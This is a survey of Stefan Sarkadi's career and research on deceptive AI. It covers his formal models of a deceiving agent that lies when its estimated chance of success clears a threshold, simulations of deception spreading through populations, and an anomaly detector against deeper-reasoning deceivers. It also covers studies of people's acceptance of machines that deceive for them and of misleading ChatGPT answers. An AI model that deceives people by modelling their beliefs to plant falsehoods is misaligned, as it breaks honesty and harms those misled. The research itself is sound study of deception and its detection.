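# Stefan Sarkadi: career and research on deceptive AI, from King's College London to the University of Lincoln

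## Education and the route into AI research, to 2016

Stefan (also written Ștefan) Sarkadi is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems could deceive people and each other. He is Associate Professor in AI for Defence and Security at the University of Lincoln in England, according to the *Core Team* page of HIDE Lab, the research group he leads. He also holds a Royal Academy of Engineering research fellowship under a scheme that supports work for the UK intelligence community.

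### From philosophy to computer science

Sarkadi went to school in Romania and came to philosophy more or less by accident. In *Stefan Sarkadi*, a profile for the outreach site I'm a Scientist, he recalls that he had to enrol at the university in person and the queue for psychology was too long. He took his BA at the West University of Timișoara between October 2011 and summer 2014. The degree left him with questions about how the mind works and what intelligence is, and he moved to the University of Edinburgh for a one-year master's in Mind, Language and Embodied Cognition, a branch of cognitive science. He finished it in August 2015.

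Both of his dissertations, which King's College London's *Stefan Sarkadi* lists by title, were about qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red or the sting of a burn. His Timișoara dissertation was about the knowledge argument, which the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Jackson imagined a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only seen black and white. If she learns something new when she first sees red, the physical facts leave something out. His Edinburgh dissertation, "Artificial Qualia: What is it like to be a robot?", was about qualia in machines.

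Sarkadi dates his interest in deception to the same undergraduate years, and on his personal website he traces it to Alan Turing's work, particularly the imitation game that Turing described in 1950. In the first version of the game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman who are out of sight and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to bring about the wrong answer, perhaps by misleading the interrogator about the length of his hair. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Sarkadi was interested in the role of deception in the game, which is usually treated as a test of intelligence. To pass, a machine has to trick people into crediting it with intelligence, "and perhaps even the property of being phenomenally conscious", as Sarkadi puts it. His mention of consciousness connects the game to the subject of the two dissertations.

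The story is a recollection from his doctoral years, and his published work turned to deception more slowly than it might suggest. The list Sarkadi gives in *Publications* has nothing on the subject before 2018. By then, fake news had given him a more topical reason to study it as well. It had shown how easily people can be manipulated with technological tools, and he worried that such tools might one day act on their own. He later wrote on the HIDE Lab website that the difficulty is to model deceptive agents in a way that adds to our understanding of them without adding to the risk.

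Between Edinburgh and his doctorate, Sarkadi worked as a research assistant in the Department of Informatics at King's College London, according to *About me*. His projects there were about market analysis and blockchain (a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no central record-keeper). He began his PhD in the same department in 2016.

### Two early papers

The first paper on Sarkadi's publication list grew out of a conference in Timișoara in November 2015, a few months after he finished at Edinburgh. In *Artificial Consciousness in an Artificial World*, Sarkadi (2016) asks how a conscious machine might come about, and his answer concerns the people observing machines more than the machines themselves.

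He assumes that consciousness is information processing and leaves aside the "hard problem" of why any processing should feel like something. His first complaint is that robots' bodies are too simple. For example, iCub, a humanoid robot that researchers use to test theories of cognition, cannot blush, and nothing in its processor corresponds to the brain's release of dopamine. A simulated body avoids these limits because a programmer can give a virtual iCub denser nerves in its skin just by changing the software.

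Simulated conversation would not be enough either. Sarkadi discusses BayesAct, a model by Jesse Hoey, Tobias Schröder and Areej Alhothali that lets a program take people's emotions into account when it interacts with them. The program behaves as though emotions mattered, but it does not simulate any emotions.

Sarkadi then argued that people attribute consciousness to one another based on complex social behaviour, such as how someone moves, talks, sweats or cries. They are already biased against robots, he thought, and might not accept that even a robot with every human trait was conscious. To address this bias, he proposed that people use virtual-reality headsets to enter a large, open-ended computer game and meet a virtual iCub that could blush and cry. An avatar would convey each person's own bodily responses to the iCub. He expected most people to treat the character as conscious after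 enough emotional encounters, but he foresaw trouble with a stubborn minority. People who know that a machine can pass for a human must also accept that they could mistake a human for a machine, and they might end up testing everyone they meet.

Sarkadi ran no experiment and described the paper as a type of research proposal. Its weak point is the inference that something is conscious because people attribute consciousness to it. In one passage he writes that anyone who simulates social interaction has simulated consciousness, and he compares being conscious to being a good or a bad person, a status that others confer. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about whether the virtual iCub feels anything will object that the game changes the players but not the iCub. On that view, the paper describes how to give many people a false belief by showing them the right cues, which is close to the problem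 Sarkadi took up next.

Sarkadi wrote the other early paper, *Religion in the public cybersphere of social machines*, with Florin Lobonț for a conference in Montpellier in November 2016. Social machines are systems in which people and computers do a job together over the web, and Wikipedia is the usual example. The paper became a chapter in a French-titled volume on religion, secularism and society in the age of the digital humanities. Its subject differs from the rest of his work, though he later returned to the theme of people and programs sharing a social space.

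### The concepts behind the research on deception

In Sarkadi's research, an agent is a program that holds information, has goals and chooses actions. For example, a program that shops for a used car on its owner's behalf holds information about the cars on offer, aims to buy a safe one within the budget, and decides whom to ask and when to pay. A market where it deals with a dozen seller programs, each with its own goals, is a multi-agent system. No single program controls what happens in the market, and the price the buyer pays depends on how all the programs respond to each other.

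In *Deception*, a two-page outline of his doctoral project from 2018, Sarkadi argues that research on deception needs BDI agents, whose programmers write out their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. An agent buying a car might believe that car 1 is safe, desire to own a safe car, and intend to ask the seller for the service record tonight, where an intention is a plan the agent has committed to. Suppose you love coffee and hate tea, but want a friend to think you like tea. You drink tea every day in front of the friend, who sees only the behaviour and reasonably but wrongly concludes that you like it. If the friend had known your intention, they would have interpreted the behaviour differently.

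Sarkadi concludes that a purely data-driven approach, which analyses only behaviour, will most likely miss what matters. The example makes a good case for building artificial deceivers whose intentions researchers can inspect. It is a weaker argument about detection, because anyone trying to catch a real deceiver must, like the friend, rely mostly on behaviour.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them in reasoning. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) draws on the two main accounts of how it works. According to theory-theory, we understand another mind by holding a stock of beliefs about it. A seller agent might hold that the buyer believes any car with a full service record is safe. According to simulation theory, we understand another mind by imagining ourselves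 in its position. The seller supposes that the buyer has just heard "this car has a full service record", reasons as the buyer would, and concludes that the buyer will now think the car is safe. Philosophers and psychologists have argued over which account fits human beings, but a programmer can combine them in an agent that takes its premises from its beliefs about the buyer and reaches its conclusions by simulation.

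Sarkadi has used agent-based models to study questions about deception in whole populations. In these simulations, many simple agents follow fixed rules while the researcher watches the overall outcome. His consciousness paper gives a simple example of the principle, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game is played on a grid where every cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives to the next round if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

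Three live cells start in a horizontal row. The two end cells die because each has only one live neighbour, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle one each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. The row has become a column, and the next round turns it back into a row. The pattern repeats forever, although the rules contain nothing about rows, columns or blinking. If the cells are replaced with agents that can deceive or trust each other, the same method can show whether deception spreads.

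Researchers in this field distinguish deceiving from lying and from bullshitting, a technical term. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in separating lies from bullshit by what the speaker knows. A seller who calls the brakes new is lying if they know the brakes are worn, and bullshitting if they have never looked, even if the brakes happen to be new.

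In a 2018 outline, Sarkadi defines deception as acting with the intention of making another agent believe something that the deceiver believes to be false. This requires a model of the hearer's mind, whereas someone can lie with no idea how the hearer will take it. A deceiver also doesn't have to lie. Suppose a seller wants to steer a buyer towards a more expensive car, and the buyer thinks the seller is a habitual liar. The seller truthfully says that the cheap car's brakes are fine, intending the buyer to believe the opposite, and the buyer does. Deception doesn't even require a statement, as the example of the tea drinker shows.

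The outline defines lying carelessly, as saying that something is true when it is false (or the reverse). Read literally, this makes every honest mistake a lie. Caminada's definition avoids the problem because it depends on what the speaker knows. In the same year, *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2018) treated all three as distinct forms of dishonesty that a programmer could give to an agent.

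### The group at King's and its Brazilian partners

At King's, Sarkadi joined the Distributed Artificial Intelligence group, which studies AI in social and economic settings where an intelligent entity may be interacting with others, according to the King's College London page *Dr Stefan Sarkadi*. He also belonged to the Cyber Security Research Group in the Department of War Studies, an unusual affiliation for a computer scientist. This affiliation fits the 2018 outline, which names intelligence analysts among the people the research should serve.

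Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons, both members of the Department of Informatics, became Sarkadi's regular co-authors. They had worked together since the early 2000s on formal dialogues between agents, in which rules determine which agent may assert, question or withdraw a claim at each point. Parsons had also worked on reasoning under uncertainty. Both subjects are relevant to deception, because a deceiver must choose what to say next while uncertain how much the other agent trusts it.

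Rafael Bordini, at the university PUCRS in Porto Alegre, contributed the programming side of the work. He is one of the developers of Jason, a language for writing BDI agents that extends the earlier, more abstract AgentSpeak. Sarkadi and colleagues chose Jason over several alternatives, partly because it automatically labels each belief with its source. In their example, an agent believes a car is safe, and a label records that the seller said so. Jason also lets a programmer distinguish an agent that believes the car is unsafe from one that has no belief either way.

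An agent can use the source label as a simple starting point for theory of mind. With one added rule, the buyer can infer that whoever told it something also believes it. This is a sensible default among honest agents, but a deceiver can exploit it.

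## Doctoral work at King's College London, 2016 to 2021

### The plan of 2018

In July 2018, Sarkadi presented his doctoral project in Stockholm at the doctoral consortium of IJCAI, one of the main international AI conferences. He wanted to find out what risks and benefits would come with artificial agents that can deceive. He proposed to build such agents, let them interact with agents that try to detect deception, and study what emerges. The scenarios would come from historical cases and intelligence analysis.

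The outline already contains the core of his later model. A deceiver wants its target to believe q. It thinks p is false, but it knows that the target takes p to imply q, so it says p and lets the target infer q. For example, a seller who wants a buyer to conclude "I should buy this car" only has to say "this car is safe". The deception always succeeds in this version, because the buyer believes whatever the seller says and the seller knows exactly how the buyer reasons.

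Sarkadi and his colleagues at King's and in Brazil wrote two papers on honest agents for a conference in Bergen that December. The papers described how agents could build models of each other's minds and use them to reach shared beliefs, even when they were unsure of each other's beliefs. The next step was to give that ability to an agent with a reason to mislead.

### Donald and Ivan

Sarkadi and colleagues published their model in the journal *AI Communications* in 2019. It has two agents, a deceiver called Donald and an interrogator called Ivan. Their definition of deception follows the one in the 2018 outline but adds that Donald must have a further goal.

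They set three conditions for a deceptive interaction. Ivan must know that he is missing some information, so that he asks for it. He must not already hold the belief that Donald wants to plant. Donald must also have a model of Ivan's mind. If Ivan reached a false belief without Donald having such a model, that might be chance, and they would not call it deception.

In their illustration, Donald is a car dealer with an unsafe BMW to sell. He knows that Ivan will want the car if he thinks it is safe. Ivan asks whether it is, and Donald tries out both possible answers on his model of Ivan. If he says the car is unsafe, Ivan has no reason to buy it. If he says it is safe, Ivan concludes that he should. The lie gets Donald what he wants, but before telling it he estimates his chance of success from three numbers between 0 and 1:

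- α is Ivan's trust in what Donald tells him.
- β is Donald's communicative skill, which in this model means his skill at reading Ivan's trust.
- γ is Donald's confidence in his model of Ivan's mind.

The estimate is the product of three probabilities, P(θ) = P(α) × P(β) × P(γ). The concepts of trust and communicative skill come from interpersonal deception theory, which the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon set out in 1996. The theory also covers cognitive load, the mental effort of keeping up a deception, but Sarkadi and colleagues left that for later work.

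A reckless Donald lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious Donald only if it is at least 0.75. Similarly, a credulous Ivan believes an answer if his trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical Ivan only if it is at least 0.75. If his trust is below his threshold, Ivan assumes that Donald is lying and believes the opposite of the answer.

In the main worked example, Donald is a cautious deceiver and Ivan is sceptical. Trust is 0.4, skill is 0.8 and confidence is 0.8, so Donald's estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26. That is far too low for him to risk a lie, so he truthfully says that the car is unsafe. But Ivan's trust of 0.4 is below his own threshold, so he takes the answer for a lie, concludes that the car is safe and decides to buy it. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and present it as their most significant result.

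A reckless Donald would have done worse with the same numbers. An estimate of 0.26 is just above his threshold, so he would have lied, and the sceptical Ivan would have disbelieved him and kept his money.

### The model as a program

Sarkadi and his co-authors also wrote the model in Jason, the agent programming language that Bordini helped to develop. Donald's model of Ivan is a list of statements about what Ivan believes, what he doesn't believe, and what he would infer from what. Under one rule, if Ivan believes X and infers Y from X, he will believe Y. Donald can also use the rule backwards, starting from the belief he wants Ivan to hold and looking for the statement that would lead Ivan to it.

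Four more rules cover the messages. When Donald receives a question, he sends the useful answer if his estimate clears his threshold. Otherwise he says what he believes, or admits that he doesn't know. When Ivan receives the reply, he stores it as a belief if he trusts Donald enough, and stores its negation if he doesn't. In their programmed car example, a reckless Donald meets a sceptical Ivan whose trust is 0.8. Donald's estimate comes to 0.51, so he lies, and Ivan believes him and buys the BMW.

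This was an advance on the dishonest agent that Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues had programmed in 2018, which did not model uncertainty or simulate its target's reasoning. A working program also shows that the definitions are precise enough to execute, but it provides no evidence about how people, or AI systems built in other ways, deceive.

### Problems with the 2019 model

The results come from checking all sixteen combinations of characters and thresholds, three of which cannot occur. Of the other thirteen, Donald lies successfully in four, lies and fails in one, and tells the truth and is believed in four. The remaining four are cases of unintended deception. Two of them involve a credulous Ivan whose trust is below 0.25, so unintended deception can occur without scepticism, though scepticism widens the range of trust over which it occurs.

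The paper assumes values for α, β and γ, on the grounds that working out how to compute them would change its focus. The multiplication is a bigger problem because it treats trust and skill as independent, although a skilled talker would probably earn more trust. It also means that Donald's estimate can never be higher than Ivan's actual trust, since multiplying by numbers below 1 only lowers it. If Donald is bad at reading people, he therefore always underestimates Ivan's trust. Real deceivers also overestimate trust and tell lies that nobody believes. The model excludes this kind of error, which may be why failed lies are so rare in it.

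Unintended deception depends on the assumption that a distrustful Ivan believes the opposite of what he hears. He could just as well stay undecided and ask a mechanic, in which case he would not conclude that the car was safe, and the unintended deception would not occur. Jason can represent an agent with no belief either way, so the authors could have included an undecided Ivan.

The name is also awkward, because the paper defines deception as requiring an intention, and in the worked example Donald has just decided not to deceive. The case fits a separate definition of *successful* deception, which depends only on the belief that Ivan ends up with. It seems more natural to say that Ivan misleads himself, and the authors come close to saying so when they write that sceptical agents are prone to deceive themselves.

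A suspected liar can exploit an Ivan like this by telling the truth, whatever we call it. Donald cannot plan this because he always simulates an Ivan who believes him. The authors note that a deliberate double bluff would require a higher order of theory of mind than they gave him.

### From MIT to Shrivenham

On 20 July 2018, the day after the Stockholm conference ended, Sarkadi began a three-month visit to the MIT Media Lab. He joined its Scalable Cooperation Group, according to a profile by REPHRAIN, a British research centre where he later worked. During this period, he also studied how deception affects a whole society.

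He presented both lines of work at a doctoral symposium on defence and security in Shrivenham, England, in November 2019. In his paper, *Deceptive Autonomous Agents* (Sarkadi, 2020), he described the threat to intelligence analysis and defence from malicious agents that develop their own reasons to act dishonestly. He asked how engineers might build agents that deceive and agents that detect deception, and how such agents might affect the common good.

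### The evolution of deception

*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) gave the fullest answer to the last part of that question. Alex Rutherford and Iyad Rahwan joined Sarkadi and his King's co-authors McBurney and Parsons on the paper. King's, the MIT Media Lab and the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund funded it.

The study uses a public goods game, which is a standard tool in economics and biology for studying cooperation. Five players each choose whether to put 1 unit into a common pot. The pot is tripled and split equally among all five, including those who put in nothing. If everyone contributes, each player receives 3 units and gains 2. If one player holds back, everyone receives 2.4, so the four contributors gain 1.4 each and the other player gains 2.4. A player always gains more by holding back than by contributing, but if everyone holds back, there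 is nothing to share.

Sarkadi and colleagues treat shared knowledge as the pot. Cooperators contribute true information, while defectors openly contribute nothing. Deceivers pretend to cooperate but contribute false information, and so escape the punishment that defectors face. Loners stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff of 0.3.

The other strategies are forms of policing, and agents that use them also contribute to the pot. Peer-punishers pay for each defector they punish. Pool-punishers pay a fixed fee in advance, much as taxpayers fund a police force. Interrogators question agents who appear to cooperate and punish the deceivers they find. Two hybrid strategies combine interrogation with either peer or pool punishment.

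Deceivers incur two penalties, cognitive load and leakage, and the formulas for these explain much of what happens in the simulations. Cognitive load is the number of agents to fool × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill), where trust is the share of the population that isn't openly defecting. Leakage, the trail of evidence a deceiver leaves behind, is the number of interrogators × (1 − skill) × 0.8. Skill is set at 0.5. The total penalty is the sum of the two multiplied by 4/99, the chance that any particular agent among the other 99 is in the same group of five.

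Each simulation had 100 agents, all of which began as defectors, and ran for 100,000 rounds. Under "strong social learning", agents always copied strategies that earned more, while under the weaker setting they only tended to. In both settings, they occasionally switched strategies at random. The table averages 1,000 runs of each version of the game at each setting. It shows the share of agents that ended up cooperating (including the various police) and free-riding (defectors and deceivers together). The rest were loners.

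| Policing available | Cooperating, strong learning | Free-riding, strong learning | Cooperating, weaker learning | Free-riding, weaker learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer- and pool-punishers, with no deceivers in the game | 99% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Peer- and pool-punishers | 20% | 62% | 19% | 62% |
| Pool-punishers and interrogators | 19% | 59% | 19% | 59% |
| Peer-punishers and interrogators | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
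| Pool-hybrids | 13% | 60% | 14% | 60% |
| Peer-hybrids | 77% | 16% | 28% | 49% |

Without deceivers, almost everyone became a peer-punisher and cooperation was nearly complete. Once deception was possible, cooperation collapsed. Deceivers rose to about 29% of the population and open defectors to 32%, even though there were still peer-punishers to punish defectors.

The payoff formulas show how the collapse can start. In a population made up entirely of peer-punishers, nobody defects, so trust is 1 and cognitive load is zero. There are also no interrogators, so there is no leakage. The first deceiver therefore keeps the contribution of 1 and loses nothing by deceiving, and other agents copy its successful strategy.

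Only the peer-hybrids restored cooperation, and only under strong social learning. A lone deceiver among 99 peer-hybrids pays 99 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 4/99 = 1.6 in penalties, which is more than the contribution it avoids. A lone deceiver among 99 pool-hybrids also pays 1.6, but it still does better than they do. Each pool-hybrid pays more than 1.7, because it owes a fee of 0.7 on top of its contribution even when there is nobody to punish. Pool-hybrids produced some recovery only when the penalty for deception was raised from 0.8 to more than 800.

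They conclude that societies should regulate shared knowledge in a decentralised way, case by case. One of their real-life examples is Silk Road, an online drugs market where members checked sellers' past dealings in public forums and earned rewards for exposing bad ones. Their conclusion is broad for a simulation in which centralised and decentralised policing differ mainly in how the police pay, by a fixed fee or by the case. The simulation leaves out other properties of real central regulators, such as expertise and legal powers. The authors point out that an earlier model of corruption also favoured decentralised punishment, but Rahwan and Rutherford helped develop that model, and the new study reuses several of its parameter values.

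Deceivers also win against the peer-hybrids if their communicative skill approaches its maximum of 1. This follows directly from the formulas, in which both costs of deceiving are zero when skill is 1, though the authors take it as a warning about future AI. How skilled real deceivers are is an empirical question, and the authors suggest calibrating the model against data on how often people lie.

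Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018) had already found that deception undermines cooperation. In their evolutionary simulation of fake news, published in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, even a very small group of deceivers, present only for a while, could push a population towards constant defection. Sarkadi and colleagues cite that work and add a comparison of ways to police deception.

### The thesis and the claim to be first

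Sarkadi's doctoral thesis, "Deception", has the same title as the 2018 outline. HIDE Lab lists the thesis under 2021, by which time he had moved to a research post in France. On its *Projects* page, HIDE Lab calls it the "first full computational treatment" of deception in AI, and the same description appears in the REPHRAIN profile. King's College London makes a narrower claim, calling it the first full treatment of deceptive machines "at the intersection of AI, Philosophy and Psychology".

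The broad version is hard to reconcile with the earlier work that Sarkadi and colleagues cite in their 2019 paper. In 1987 D. R. Lambert built a cognitive model of deception around a game of battleships between a person and a computer. Chiaki Sakama and Martin Caminada defined several types of deception in formal logic in 2010, and Sakama published another formal account in 2015. In the closest precedent, a 2010 doctoral thesis at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Micah Clark designed a "lying machine" that used theory of mind to construct persuasive but fallacious arguments. Clark also tested the arguments on people, while neither the 2019 model nor the 2021 simulations involved human tests.

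Whether that claim holds therefore depends on what "full" means. Sarkadi's doctoral work was unusually broad, covering the reasoning of a single deceiver, a working program, and the effects of deception on a population. The 2019 paper makes a more modest claim that is easier to accept, namely that it is one of the first attempts in AI to combine theory of mind with two established theories of deceptive communication and implement the result.

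The thesis did not settle the subject of deception. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli saw no overarching theory of deception for agents that learn. Donald and Ivan do not learn. In *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, Sarkadi (2024) wrote that there was still no computational theory that could fully explain the role of deception in societies where people and machines interact.

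### A later use of the work

A November 2026 paper shows what researchers now take from the doctoral work. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created a collection of 5,000 utterances from 250 games of Avalon to train language models to recognise deception. In these games, three "good" players try to identify two secret saboteurs through discussion. Language models generated nearly all of the dialogue.

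They cite the 2018 outline to argue that a defence against deception has to start from the structure of deception, and they describe the 2019 model as a formal combination of theory of mind with the two communication theories. They use these and other theories to sort the players' statements into 37 tactics. They also point out that the 2019 paper came with no corpus, and they set out to provide one.

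They did not adopt the model's arithmetic. Their investigator handles distrust better than Ivan does. For each player, it writes one explanation that assumes the player is good and another that assumes the player is a saboteur, then picks one of five levels of suspicion. It can therefore doubt a statement without believing the opposite.

Saad and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on these examples. Their best version named both saboteurs and no one else in 18 of 25 new games, matching the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 and beating GPT-5.6 Sol (16). In 20 games between human players, training improved the model's round-by-round detection of saboteurs but did not consistently improve its final verdicts. In 2018 Sarkadi had expected a purely data-driven approach to miss hidden intentions. The Avalon detector also learns from data, but its data include written guesses about what each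 player believes and wants others to believe.

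## Research posts in France and London, 2020 to 2025

### Inria, King's and the intelligence fellowship

Sarkadi was a postdoctoral fellow on the French Riviera in 2020 and 2021, at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, and 3IA Côte d'Azur, a regional AI institute. He remained affiliated with Inria as an associate researcher. In 2022 he published a paper with Andrea Tettamanzi and Fabien Gandon of Inria's Wimmics group about interoperability, the ability of programs from different makers to exchange information. HIDE Lab argues that financial incentives and business strategies also shape interoperability, which engineers tend to treat as a technical matter.

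He then returned to King's as a postdoctoral researcher on PRAISE, a project with Natalia Criado and Jose Such within the REPHRAIN centre. His papers with them are about smart assistants and how to protect the personal information they handle. He probably held this post in 2021 or 2022, since King's places it between Inria and his next post. The dates are uncertain because the work history in which he lists his other posts by year omits it, and REPHRAIN's profile of him, dated October 2023, still describes it as his current job.

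The date of his fellowship is more certain, because it appears in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK IC Postdoctoral Research Fellowships 2022*. The scheme funds unclassified basic research of interest to the intelligence and security services, and HIDE Lab puts the grant at £200,000. The project, "Enhancing deception analysis with storytelling AI", was meant to help intelligence analysts with inference to the best explanation, which involves comparing several accounts of the same events and accepting the one that best explains the evidence. Sarkadi wanted software to generate the accounts, as stories about how the parties had interacted.

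In 2023, King's made Sarkadi a proleptic lecturer. British universities use this term for someone on a research fellowship who has been promised a full lectureship when the fellowship ends. King's still lists him as a research fellow in its profile of him, although he has since left for Lincoln.

Sarkadi also set up HIDE Lab at King's during these years, as an international hub for AI research on deception. Its founding date is unclear, but the lab existed by the 2024 round of doctoral projects at Safe and Trusted AI, a training centre that King's runs with Imperial College London. One project in that round, *Deceptive AI & Society*, included a place in the lab.

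### Would people accept an agent that lies for them?

Sarkadi's doctoral papers had no human participants, but for *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) surveyed people in the United States about deceptive machines in the workplace. They recruited 810 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 424 of them passed the attention checks and finished the survey.

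Each participant read five stories about someone who deceives as part of a job: a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, and spokespeople for a drug company and a government. The deceiver was always a machine for 219 participants and always a person for the other 205. The deceiver acted for the participant's benefit, deceived the participant for someone else's benefit, or dealt only with strangers.

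The marketing machine, for example, deceives without lying, in the terms of Sarkadi's earlier work. It makes no false statements, but it has learned that most people think a quarter is more than a third, and it designs its offers to exploit the mistake.

Participants rated the deceivers on scales from 0 to 10 and judged machines and people almost identically. The gap in moral permissibility was 0.02 points, and the margin of error makes a real gap of more than about 0.4 unlikely. Ratings of trust and willingness to buy the service were also nearly the same for machines and people. Whether the participant gained from the deception or was deceived made no significant difference. Acceptance was also high, since the published regression coefficients imply an average of about 7 out of 10 for both permissibility and trust.

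The difference between machine and human deceivers was that participants held whoever gained from the deception about half a point less responsible when a machine did the deceiving. If this result holds elsewhere, a manager could slightly reduce their own blame by having software deceive people for them.

There are reasons to doubt the ratings, though. A trust score of 7 is strange for an agent that participants had just watched deceive someone. More religious participants also gave higher scores on all seven measures. They found the deception more permissible and trusted the deceiver more, yet held everyone involved more responsible. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that religious belief may influence how people take to AI. A simpler explanation is that some participants moved every slider to the right, including the one for how religious they were. Such careless answers would also help to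 hide any difference between machines and people.

The authors warn that the sample does not represent the United States, let alone other cultures. They also note that none of the stories involved large-scale malicious deception.

### An arms race in theory of mind

Sarkadi returned to simulation to study malicious deception. In *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), he modelled a society of deceivers and investigators with different depths of theory of mind.

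The car dealer from his doctoral work can illustrate the levels. At the first level, the dealer works out what a buyer will believe on hearing that the car is safe. At the second, the buyer realises that the dealer is doing this and discounts the claim. At the third, the dealer expects a suspicious buyer and tells the truth in order to be disbelieved, a deliberate double bluff that the 2019 model could not represent.

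Sarkadi called the simulation the Evolutionary Deception Game. It produced a cycle in which investigators had to reason one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them, which gave deceivers a reason to go deeper too. Extra depth affected the two sides differently, and the outcome also depended on population size and how agents learned from one another. He concluded that theory of mind drives deception and is also the defence against it.

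Some human evidence supports the second half of that conclusion. In his 2024 paper on deception analysis, Sarkadi describes interrogators who pretend to know something so that the suspect accidentally confirms it. Studies have found that interrogators trained in such methods are better at detecting deception. But Sarkadi accepts that people cannot keep adding levels forever, and the simulation cannot show where real deceivers and investigators would stop.

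In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Sarkadi's collaborator Alon describes a model in which a buyer feigns interest in the item they like less, to mislead the seller about their preferences. A seller who understands the trick starts to ignore the buyer's behaviour altogether. In later work, Alon found that agents with deep theory of mind resist manipulation better but also read intentions into random or harmless behaviour, much as a paranoid person might. Alon presents this as a different pattern from Sarkadi's arms race. If deeper reasoning can harm the agent that does it, the race should slow down at some point.

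### An agent that notices it is out of its depth

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against deception that does not require the victim to reason more deeply. Sarkadi is one of its six authors, and it first appeared as a preprint in 2024.

An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP) is an established framework for agents that are unsure what other agents believe and want. Such an agent keeps a list of possible opponent types, with a probability for each. After each opponent move, it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made that move, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

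The agent's list of possible opponents includes only those who reason less deeply than it does. Updating can only shift probability among the types on the list, so a deeper opponent can choose moves that make it look like a harmless type. More careful updating will not help the agent, because the opponent's true type isn't on the list.

The addition, labelled ℵ (aleph), is an anomaly detector. It compares the opponent's behaviour with what the agent's own model predicts. If the two don't match, the agent infers that something is wrong, even though it cannot identify what, and switches to a defensive policy that does not depend on its beliefs about the opponent.

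Alon and colleagues tested this in two games. The first is a repeated ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. Once the alarm goes off, the agent adopts a "grim trigger" and withdraws cooperation for good, which gives a deceiver who expects this a reason to behave. The second is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Only one player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the other has to infer it from that player's moves. If the agent becomes suspicious in this game, it plays the strategy with the least bad worst case. In these tests the detector reduced exploitation by deeper reasoners and made outcomes more equal.

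Unlike the sceptical Ivan of the 2019 model, this agent can stop relying on its beliefs about an opponent without adopting the opposite ones. Its weakness is that a false alarm, set off by an honest partner's unusual offer, could cause a permanent breakdown that leaves both sides worse off. Alon and colleagues recognise that a detector can be too sensitive and suggest that a similar oversensitivity may lie behind suspicious or conspiratorial thinking in people.

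### ChatGPT and banal deception

Sarkadi supervised Zhan, Xu and colleagues' study of misleading chatbots, *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The term "banal deception" comes from the media scholar Simone Natale and refers to false beliefs that people form because of how they respond to a technology, even though the technology does not intend to deceive them.

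They surveyed 220 people in the UK and the US who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had already received what they considered deceptive answers. Because of that second condition, the study cannot show how common the problem is. Participants picked the kinds of deception they had met from a list:

- 54% had received oversimplified answers.
- 47% had received outdated information. (The text of the paper says 42%, but the count of 104 people in its chart gives 47%.)
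- 40% had received factual errors.
- 27% had received misleading implications.
- 16% had received fabricated stories.

Half of the respondents had encountered such answers while using ChatGPT for research. Afterwards, 54% kept using it as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. When asked who was responsible, 50% blamed its designers, 21% ChatGPT and 10% users.

The analysis of how different groups reacted is less reliable. According to the abstract, education influenced whom people held responsible, but the table of results shows no such effect. The results for gender and knowledge of AI are also reported as significant at 0.006, although the paper's threshold is 0.005.

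In January and February 2024, Zhan and Xu's team interviewed 12 of the participants. One had asked for a list of leading figures in marketing and got a mix of real and invented names. Partly correct answers troubled people most, because they were hard to check. A solicitor admitted to accepting ChatGPT's answers on unfamiliar subjects without checking them. Eight used it less for the kind of task where it had misled them, while some others had come to trust it more as they learned what it was good for.

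Survey participants were asked which version of ChatGPT they used, but the paper does not report the answers or separate the results by version. At the time of the interviews, free users had GPT-3.5 and paying users could choose GPT-4. The findings therefore describe a product that was already old when the paper came out. The complaints about outdated information are the least likely to still apply, since chatbots now routinely search the web.

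It is also doubtful how much of this is deception. An oversimplified answer may just be a poor one, and the researchers supplied the categories themselves. Nine of the 12 interviewees said that ChatGPT did not deceive intentionally. One said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Sarkadi's definition of deception requires intention, which supports the interviewee's view. The study is better evidence of how people cope with an unreliable source than of deception by machines.

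### Sarkadi's views on autonomous deceivers

The paper on ChatGPT relies on a distinction from "Deceptive AI and Society", which Sarkadi published in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* in 2023. One kind of deceptive AI would deceive as people do, by modelling a target's mind and planning to plant a false belief in it. The other misleads people only because of their biases and the setting they use it in.

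Sarkadi also introduced the idea of a "deceptive AI ecosystem", which includes business decisions, social norms and markets as well as the technology. Zhan and colleagues use this idea to argue that language models have no incentive to deceive but badly regulated organisations do, especially when they are racing to release products.

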